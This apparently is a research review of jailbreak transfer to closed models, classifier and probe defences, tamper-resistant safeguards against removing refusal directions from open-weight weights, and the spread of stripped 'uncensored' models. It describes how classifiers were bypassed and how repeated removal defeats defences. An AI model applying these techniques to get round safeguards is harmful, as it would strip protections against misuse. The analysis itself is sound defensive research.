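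The attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 99.7% of the time on average against 26 open-weight models. Two versions of the attack succeeded 44.3% and 46.7% of the time against GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, and 1.7% and 18.7% of the time against the newer GPT-5. The paper also offers a proof that prompts of this kind are guaranteed to transfer. That guarantee is hard to reconcile with a fall from 99.7% to 18.7%, but the proof holds only for models that meet its assumptions, and a commercial service includes components besides the model.

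In the same test, GPT-4.1 answered 16.3% of the harmful requests apparently with no attack applied, so the stronger version added about 30 percentage points. The 2023 suffix method, in a form meant for transfer, got GPT-4.1 to answer 31.3% of the requests and GPT-5 to answer none.

Lian and colleagues attribute the low success on GPT-5 mainly to a separate content filter on Microsoft's Azure service. They write that the model often began a harmful answer before the filter stopped it. But according to the notice they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter. If so, the notice is not evidence that GPT-5 had started to comply. And if GPT-4.1 was behind the same filter, the filter alone cannot explain why GPT-5 was so much harder to attack. Some of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

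*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested prompts prepared on open models against five closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At most 34% of the prompts worked on OpenAI's o3-mini, and they generally worked more often on the other four.

The 34% is a share of prompts that had already succeeded on an open model. On the open model behind that figure, the attack had worked for 46.5% of the harmful requests. Someone starting from the full list of requests would therefore get answers from o3-mini to about

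0.465 × 0.34 ≈ 16%

of them, or somewhat more if some prompts that failed on the open model would have worked on o3-mini. Transfer rates from different studies are hard to compare unless each one makes clear which prompts it counted.

The newest closed model in either study is GPT-5, from 2025. There seems to be no public test of the same kind on closed models current in late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though one may exist. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* is the closest in date. It used four families of automated attack on two slightly older Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful aims, but it focuses on how well the models resist these attacks rather than on transfer from open models.

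### What activations add to a prompt

Both attacks needed an open model to practise on, but neither appears to have used its activations. The "semantic representation" in Lian and colleagues' title refers to the meaning of a reply, and their attack works with text and the probabilities a model assigns to it. Nahin and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to an open model, but they select prompts based on its answers.

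On GPT-4.1, two older methods that only exchange text with the target did almost as well as the best attack in the study, with success rates of 41.0% and 43.3% compared with 46.7%. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, which would make the lead over the better text method ten requests. Both older methods failed completely on GPT-5, so preparing an attack on an open model may matter more when the target is harder, although the attacks also differ in other ways.

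Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Refusal Before Decoding*. They modified an existing automated attack, which scores candidate prompts by a model's output, to score them by a refusal signal in the activations instead. They then prepared prompts with both versions on three open-weight models. The activation version had a similar success rate and cut the time per search round by up to 72%.

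Its prompts transferred to other models as well as or better than the ordinary ones "in several configurations", which implies they did worse in others. The results are good evidence that using activations makes prompts easier to prepare, but weak evidence that it makes them transfer better, particularly to a service with its own filters. The activation signal was more useful on the largest of the three models, which has 27 billion parameters. The other two have only 3 and 4 billion, so the evidence for a trend with size comes from one model.

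Similar representations might help an attacker who first trains an open model to imitate a closed one. In Angell and colleagues' imitation experiment, prompts newly prepared on the imitator also transferred better. The imitated models were all open-weight, but any customer can get harmless answers from a closed model. Anthropic restricts such imitation to some extent. Its filters around Claude Fable 5 look for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers and pass those requests to a weaker model, according to an announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

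### Filters around the model

A prompt prepared on an open model has been shown only to get around that model's refusal training. A closed service may also have a filter that the attacker has never been able to practise against. If a prompt has a 40% chance of getting around the closed model's refusal training and an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, it succeeds 2% of the time. In practice the two chances are not independent, because a well-disguised request may get past both.

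Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters of this kind. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed, and uses it to generate artificial examples for training the classifiers. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to bypass it but refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version that refused far fewer.

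Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

Other filters do much worse. Nahin and colleagues tested their prompts on two versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI moderation services, and on average about 82% of the prompts from one open model got through. These filters checked only the prompt. Llama Guard is also public, so attackers can test attacks against it on their own machines, which they cannot do with Anthropic's classifiers.

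The first constitutional classifiers had a related weakness, because they checked requests and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attacks that made each look harmless when read without the other. Such disguises also reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model lost about 85% of its above-chance accuracy under the first disguise and about half under the second. The loss may not always be this large, since Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks did less damage to more capable models.

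The newer classifiers read each reply together with the request that produced it. This takes more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. In an intermediate version, a small classifier checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, so the average was 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the large one on everything. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable, because it only sent the traffic it flagged to the larger one for another check.

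In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reads the activations that the guarded model has already computed. It estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful as

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·a* + *b*))

where *a* is the activations, *w* is a direction learned from labelled examples, and *b* sets how far along that direction an exchange must be to count as harmful. The defence therefore relies on the same kind of internal signal that attackers exploit in open models. The whole system adds about 1% to the computing cost, and it flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial.

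Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. Research on open models only partly supports this, because successful jailbreaks often weaken the refusal signal. They less often weaken the separate harmfulness signal, which is closer to what Anthropic's probe is meant to detect. Customers also cannot see the probe's score, so they cannot easily search for prompts that lower it.

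### How strong the test results are

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each version of the system, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the first-generation design, and one in 198,000 against the final system.

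The new system is probably stronger, but the apparent improvement, almost fourfold, is based on too few successful attacks to prove it. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks, and chance alone would reduce that to one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

Anthropic gives more weight to universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject. Testers found none for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. The paid testers had also failed to find an attack that made the intermediate version fully answer all eight questions, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system may therefore be better evidence of what ordinary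 testers can do than of what a determined expert can do.

The classifiers in these tests cover only weapons capable of mass harm. The transfer studies used a much broader range of requests, including fraud and hate speech, so nobody can estimate from the two sets of figures how often a transferred prompt would get past Anthropic's system.

### Monitoring, account closures and patches

An attacker can practise on a downloaded open model without leaving a record with anyone else, but the developer of a closed model can log every attempt to use the resulting attack. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker needs about 35 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The paid testers, who had permission, needed about 53,000 queries for each high-risk attack on the first-generation classifiers. Anyone else would have to send their queries from accounts that the developer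 can close. A patient attacker can open new accounts, but this adds cost and delay that someone running a downloaded model never faces.

In a July 2026 post about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its safeguards include safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring, which means checking use after the fact. None of the transfer studies measured the effect of monitoring or account closures, because a study normally ends once the model has replied.

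A developer can also respond to an attack after learning of it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Amazon researchers soon found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for all users, trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. The new classifier also causes more false alarms on ordinary programming tasks.

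The developer of an open-weight model has no such option. Even for a closed model, though, the 99% figure applies to only one known technique, and according to the same post, it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

It can also be unclear whether a reported bypass matters. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, and concluded that the technique exposed no unique abilities, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A similar dispute had already arisen in launch week, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

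Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with other companies. It scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. An attack success rate doesn't measure this gain, since a prompt can work every time and still give the attacker nothing new. The rating also depends on what other tools are available, so the release of a capable open-weight model could lower the severity of a jailbreak on a closed one.

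In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the draft scale's five levels, so the statement doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

When the classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore restrict access to the ability that Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8, and an attacker who fails to get past them gets only the help that Opus 4.8 provides.

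For the newest models, the filters depend on the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. A prompt that worked on the shared model could therefore have different results in the two products, and protection for Mythos 5.2 depends more on Anthropic's judgement of the applicant.

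## Safeguards designed to survive changes to the weights

Open-weight models are released without the external filters and account checks that protect closed models, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives deliberate changes to the weights. Until recently, they mostly meant changes made by harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether two such defences also withstand an attacker who removes a refusal direction without any training. One failed almost completely. The other may have held up better, but the paper's figures for it conflict, and it made the model lose much of its general knowledge.

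### Two defences against harmful training

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples uses these steps to reduce the loss on harmful answers.

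TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates harmful fine-tuning before the model's release. In each round, the developer fine-tunes the current model on harmful examples for several steps and measures how much more likely the resulting model is to give harmful answers than refusals. The developer then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage next time. After hundreds of rounds, it should be difficult to make the model behave harmfully through fine-tuning. A second loss keeps the model close to the original on harmless requests.

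SEAM lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes it damage the model. If an attacker takes a small step of size *η* to reduce the harmful loss, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by about

change in ordinary loss ≈ −*η* × |*g*ₕ| × |*g*ₒ| × cos *θ*

where *g*ₕ and *g*ₒ are the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses and *θ* is the angle between them. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the cosine negative. If both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and the step size is 0.1, then each step towards harmful answers raises the ordinary loss by 0.05. The attacker should end up with a model that is willing to help and no longer able to. The formula holds only for small steps, though, and the angle can change as the weights move.

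Both defences are designed to counter attacks that train the model further. Deleting a refusal direction involves no gradient steps, so TAR has not prepared the model for it and it does not trigger SEAM's trap. Kuo and colleagues attribute this gap to the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. If the model already has the knowledge from pretraining, the attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

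### Removing refusal from the defended models

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and three public sets of harmful requests. Without an attack, the SEAM version gave harmful answers to 0% to 2% of requests. Removing refusal directions raised this to 73%, 93% and 96% on the three sets, compared with 85% to 97% for the undefended model. SEAM therefore offered almost no protection on two of the three sets. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in a smaller Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard.

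These figures are generous to the attack because Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited copies of the model and counted a request as answered if any copy gave a harmful answer. On the set where the full search scored 73%, a single edit chosen at random averaged 4%. A real attacker would test the copies and keep a good one, and the best single copy's success rate lies somewhere between 4% and 73%.

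Counting the best of many attempts also inflates the judge's error rate. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 96 harmless replies about 62% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). Errors on similar replies are unlikely to be independent, so the real inflation is probably much smaller. The same inflation affects the undefended model, so the comparison between that model and SEAM is more reliable than either figure alone.

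TAR looks much stronger in the main results, where removal succeeded on 26%, 62% and 33% of the requests in the three sets. But an appendix to the same version of the paper gives 68% and 77% for the second and third sets. It also reports that five randomly chosen edits together succeeded on 52% of the third set, which is impossible if all 96 succeeded on only 33%. A further experiment with a different judge gives 83% on the first set instead of 26%. In that experiment, removal succeeded on 98% of requests against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. TAR did better than SEAM when the researchers counted the best of all 96 edits to this model, but the conflicting figures leave the size of the difference unclear. With five random edits, removal succeeded more often against TAR than against SEAM on the second and third sets. On a small Qwen model, even the full search succeeded more often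 against TAR (26% of requests) than against SEAM (16%).

Where TAR had an advantage, part of it may come from damage to the model. On a four-option test of academic knowledge, the undefended model scored 68%, the SEAM version 63% and the TAR version 47%. Guessing would score 25%, so the TAR version lost nearly half its above-chance accuracy. A model that knows less will probably give fewer harmful answers, but few people would choose to use it.

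TAR also offers only partial protection against the attack it was built to resist. Zhang found in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT thesis, that TAR makes a model harder to tamper with but still susceptible to fine-tuning.

### Training under simulated removal

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea of rehearsal to the removal of directions. During training, ART computes refusal directions, finds the removal that makes harmful answers most likely, and changes the weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing them.

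The paper's summary reports a gain of 10% to 20%, which matches what ART added to SEAM and TAR. In the experiment with the second judge, adding ART cut the success rate of removal from 98% to 78% for SEAM and from 83% to 67% for TAR. ART alone produced a larger drop, from 99% to 65%, but the model still answered about two thirds of the requests. ART alone did nothing against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining TAR and ART reduced this to 43%.

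The rehearsal made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. When the researchers added ART to a TAR version of that model, however, false refusals fell from 13.5% to 5%, so the side effect depends on the model's earlier training.

Yu and colleagues used a similar idea earlier in refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is suppressed. According to Young's summary, ReFAT cut the success rate of refusal-removal attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. A later method, DeepRefusal, randomly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. Young puts the reduction for DeepRefusal at about 95%.

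All these methods assume that an attacker will remove something close to what the developer removed in training. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker running a standard tool, but weak for one who has read the paper describing the method.

### Longer and more varied refusals

Another approach changes what the model says when it refuses. Refusals tend to be short and to sound alike. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal where an attacker can easily find it. With help from GPT-4o, they wrote longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline, and then explain why. For example, a model asked about faking the sender of an email first explains what email spoofing is.

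The researchers fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 4,289 such refusals, mixed with a somewhat larger number of ordinary answers. After a refusal direction was removed, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models. Removal also did more damage to the fine-tuned models' other abilities. The Llama-2 version's share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 89%, while the original Llama-2 stayed fully coherent. The researchers believe that refusal has become entangled with the model's other abilities. If so, an attacker can't remove it without losing some quality.

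The refusal figures probably make the defence look somewhat better than it is. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral description and then stopped, without declining anything, could have counted as a refusal. The attack also removed only one direction at a time, and the defence is based on the assumption that an attacker will do no more than that.

Labunets's experiments with varied opening words rest on the same assumption. They also suggest a practical obstacle, because a developer could write thousands of varied refusals and still get a model that starts nearly all of its refusals with "I". In one public collection of safety examples, the refusals began in many more ways than the model's own refusals of the same requests.

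### Hiding the direction

Some defences try to make the attacker remove the wrong thing, rather than making refusal survive a removal. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the parts of a model that write the refusal signal so that they write a random stand-in, or alias, and adjusts the later parts that read the signal to read the alias instead. Comparing average activations should then give the attacker much less useful information.

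The results depended on the model. Truong uses a refusal score that is higher the more a model leans towards refusing. After removal, the aliases raised this score from 5.7 to 7.8 on Llama-3-8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 on Gemma-2-9B, a far larger gain that still left the score negative. The Gemma model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems also fell from 56% to 34%.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) gives the attacker a false signal to find. It repurposes a few units that contribute little to the model's output. When one of these units detects the refusal signal, it adds a much larger decoy signal at right angles to it. The decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so harmless requests hardly trigger it.

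Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones by 4 along the refusal direction and by 40 along the decoy. The attacker's average difference then overlaps with the refusal direction by only

4 / √(4² + 40²) ≈ 0.1

where 1 would mean that the two directions are the same. The attacker deletes what is mostly a decoy, and the refusal mechanism should go on working.

On Llama-3-8B, the decoys cut the success rate of a standard removal from 85% to 1.8%, and they brought it below 10% in six model families. Each run took about two minutes on one graphics processor, while the trained defences need hours per model.

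Aliases and decoys both fail if the attacker has the original weights, because removing refusal from those is as easy as before. Truong says this and recommends his method to developers only before a first release. That rules out most of the open-weight models in use today, because people have already downloaded the unprotected files. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker will not fine-tune the model, but may know that it contains decoys.

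Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go after the difference between the averages itself. Their measure of how well a direction separates harmful from harmless requests is

separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

The defense trains the model to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, measured as the squared difference between the two groups' averages divided by the sum of their variances. If the averages are 4 and 0 and each group has a variance of 1, the separation is 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 1 and 0, it falls to 0.5, and the two groups largely overlap. Each round of training uses the requests that are still easiest to separate. Other parts of the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it has to represent the distinction in some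 other way. After a standard removal of the refusal direction, a defended 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average harm score of 0.05, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model.

This seems to contradict Kuo and colleagues, who found the clearest separation between harmful and harmless requests in the models that best resisted removal. They suggest that a model must tell the two apart to refuse. Both could be right, because INSEP blurs the difference only along the direction an attacker is expected to compute.

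### When the attacker adapts

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have tested defences against harmful fine-tuning largely with fixed attacks that take no account of the defence. Such a test can show that a defence stops the attack its designers had in mind, but it gives little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who tries something else after the first attack fails. Trying again takes almost no effort when the model is on the attacker's own machine.

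Muhamed and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who removes a direction, recomputes the averages on the edited model, removes what is left, and repeats. They also used an automated tool that searches for an effective edit. Their results for Llama-3-8B show how much the choice of test matters.

| Defence | One removal | Repeated removal (worst result) | Automated search (best trial) | Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered |
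|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | not reported | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend are defences that train a model to change its activations on harmful content. The decoy figure for repeated removal comes from a variant with several groups of decoys.

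Every defence let through more than half of the requests under repeated removal, despite the strong results in the first column. ReFAT stopped almost all of the attacks it resembles but almost none of the automated ones, and it refused two in five harmless requests. RepBend nearly defeated the automated tool but still failed against repeated removal.

The repeated attack did leave the attacker with a model that was worse at conversation. On a ten-point test, the undefended model scored 7.9 before any attack, while the defended models scored between 4.0 and 6.2 after the last round of removals. This is only partial protection, because a worse model may still be good enough for many purposes.

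Brugere and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. According to their survey, no earlier paper proposing a defence against removal had tried more than one attack of that kind. They also wanted to catch defences that look safe because the model has broken down, and so they used a combined score:

score = (1 − harm) × (worst of three behaviour measures) × (share of knowledge kept)

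The behaviour measures are the share of replies that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. One defence reduced harm to 0.003 on a small Llama model, but that model refused 86% of harmless requests, so its combined score can be at most about 0.14.

INSEP averaged 0.80, the next best defence 0.56, and the undefended models 0.47. Each of the six other defences did worse than no defence on at least one model, and ReFAT and Truong's aliases also did worse on average. The team was testing its own method and mostly ran the other defences at their published settings. Still, when it tuned several of them on one model, none matched INSEP.

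Averaging over attacks can also mislead. A defence with a harm score of 0.05 against four attacks and 0.85 against a fifth averages 0.21, but an attacker will use the fifth. Brugere and colleagues therefore also scored each defence by its worst result. INSEP lost 7% of its combined score by this measure, compared with an average loss of 36%.

INSEP has considerable limits. The attackers mostly computed their directions from requests much like those in INSEP's training, and none used optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model. The paper excludes harmful fine-tuning from its main comparison because this attack "fails to differentiate defenses". In a short test on one small model, INSEP's harm score after this fine-tuning was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for no defence, and none of the seven defences did appreciably better. That is a sensible reason to leave an attack out of a ranking,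 but anyone deciding whether to release a model should probably treat these scores as the main result.

Even a test that uses the right kind of attack can produce a wrong result. Young notes that small changes to an attack's configuration can reverse a finding that a safeguard is durable. Brugere and colleagues repeated both the training and most of the attacks with different random starting points, which earlier researchers seldom did. Developers also have to worry about attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the published weights will still be available when someone invents them. The decoy method appeared only two months before Brugere and colleagues' paper, too late for them to include it.

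### Leaving the knowledge out

All the defences so far try to protect the model's refusals but leave its harmful knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require eliminating that knowledge. The most direct way to do this is never to train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities from the filtering.

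For comparison, Qi and colleagues needed six updates to undo most of the refusals in a Llama 2 chat model. The two results measure different things, since those updates changed whether the model would answer, while an attack on a filtered model has to restore missing knowledge. Filtering is attractive because restoring knowledge is harder. Deleting a refusal direction adds none, so an attacker has to find the relevant texts and train the model on them, which is hard for the people who would need the model's help.

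Filtering is less effective at making refusals last. Agnihotri and colleagues tested a small model pretrained on filtered text, and it still lost many of its refusals after abliteration. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise found a safety-pretrained model brittle under attacks that removed refusal or combined malicious standing instructions with a compliant opening to the reply. These results are compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured whether a model would answer, while O'Brien and colleagues measured what it knew. A filtered model might answer every question about a pathogen and get most of the answers wrong.

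O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. Filtering limits what a model can contribute from memory, but a model that has never read about a technique may still be able to explain a paper about it or help with a step that has gone wrong. Filtering cannot prevent this because whoever runs an open-weight model decides which documents and tools to connect to it.

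More capable models may need less help of this kind, because a model has to learn ordinary biology and chemistry to be useful, and a strong one might work out part of what the filter removed. We can't tell from models with 6.9 billion parameters how much a model a hundred times larger could work out. Testing this directly would mean pretraining such a model, perhaps twice. Developers also have to choose which topics to filter before pretraining begins, and filtering can't protect a model that has already been released.

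Filtering training data is most plausible where the danger lies in specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. It is less suited to programming, because repairing a security flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it, and a model learns to recognise flaws from ordinary code, bug reports and corrections. A developer could leave out collections of finished attack programs, but a model that is good at finding mistakes in software could still find the ones useful to an attacker. Leaving out the bug reports and corrections too would make it a poor programmer. Fraud and harassment are even harder to filter out, because writing a persuasive lie to a stranger takes little more skill than writing a good letter.

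## Stripped models in circulation and what they can do

Defences built into the weights can protect only models that developers have not yet released. People have stripped most of the refusals from open-weight models already in use and posted thousands of the resulting copies, and at least one company sells access to such a copy. People can therefore now get a model that seldom refuses without knowing what a refusal direction is. The harm these copies do is harder to establish, because most tests measure only whether a model answers, and attackers rarely reveal which model they used.

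### From a published method to a supply of files

People were already sharing "uncensored" models in 2023, before anyone had published a refusal direction. After Arditi and colleagues described their edit in 2024, practitioners published workflows for applying it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study from Drexel University, found that the number of modified models grew most in the second half of 2024. The timing suggests that the new method helped, but the study also links jumps in the number to releases of major open models, so the method's share of the growth is unknown.

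The study searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, for words such as "abliterated", "uncensored" and "roleplay". By September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories, most holding a single model, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The search covered every way of weakening safeguards, and a word like "roleplay" probably also matched some models that nobody had stripped.

One person can account for several downloads, because someone who runs a model on a new cloud machine usually downloads it again. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, and the modified ones made up about 0.4% of them.

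Five of the 1,303 accounts served 60.6% of the recorded downloads, and one account hosted 18.5% of the repositories. Most of the large accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams, some of whom convert models into formats that run on ordinary computers. One edited model can appear in several formats, so there are probably far fewer separate edits than files. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which suits consumer hardware.

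Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. The Drexel search found more in 2025, but it used many more words and also looked at model names and descriptions, so the lower count doesn't show that the supply has shrunk. The models' abilities have probably changed more than their number. Uploaders now offer stripped versions of Kimi K3.1 and GLM-5.3, which are among the most capable open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

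### Where the platform draws the line

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A stripped model may be able to do all of these things even though nobody designed it to. Whether the policy prohibits a model depends on the model's purpose, and the clearest evidence of that is usually the uploader's description.

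In early October, Hugging Face removed a copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped copy of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts still offered models marketed for attacks, including one whose creators said they had tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

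Removing a file can still matter, even though determined criminals can strip a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, made this point to Stokel-Walker, distinguishing a criminal who strips a model from a site that distributes it to everyone. Because a few accounts serve most of the downloads, the platform could also reduce casual access considerably by acting against them.

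### Selling access

Large models need expensive hardware, so not everyone who downloads one can run it. If a company hosts the model, its customers don't need that hardware. Hosted uncensored models were rare at first. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a major service that gives customers access to AI models.

At the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto start-up began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed the mechanisms behind refusal. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and says the model is for offensive security work, red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) and testing AI agents. According to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026), the company said its models would still not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

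Because the company hosts the model, it can enforce such rules much as the developer of a closed model does. But the protection depends on how much the company wants to refuse, and its selling point is that it refuses less.

In Gizmodo, Wright called it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a "grey market" of companies selling similar access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it "alarming" that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation. These objections concern what the service makes possible. Wright did not report any misuse by customers, but the article appeared two days after the launch, so there had been little time for misuse to come to light.

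### A test with terrorist requests

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The pilot covered nearly 2,500 graded answers from 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight. Two of the open-weight models, stripped copies that third parties had posted publicly, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. In another 15%, the model first refused or warned about the danger but then supplied the content. Graders found that around a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. To judge this, the organisation had a program run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the model's answer.

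Fifteen of the 27 models tested gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Only two of the 27 had lost their safeguards, so at least 13 of those 15 still had ordinary safeguards. Compliance also depended on the user's stated purpose. It was 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same.

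The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed, and it tested two stripped models, too few to represent the thousands that exist. If the answers were spread evenly, each model gave about 90 answers. Each test was a single request and answer, with no follow-up or jailbreak. The organisation therefore calls its figures lower bounds, which is reasonable for models that still refuse. A persistent user would get more out of those models but could not raise a compliance rate that is already 100%, so the pilot may overstate the practical difference between stripped and ordinary models. The pilot did not measure whether anyone had used such answers in a real attack.

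The Drexel study found a similar gap on a different set of 50 requests, on topics such as fraud and election disinformation. Its 20 modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones. The groups contained different numbers of models, so some of the gap may come from differences that predate the modifications.

The choice of judge model mattered in this study too. The study's author labelled 300 replies by hand for whether each one complied, then compared five candidate judges against those labels. GPT-5 agreed with the author 99.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 only 68.3%, so the study used GPT-5. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion, but this compares only how often they complied, and the smaller models' answers may have been less useful.

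### Willingness and competence after removal

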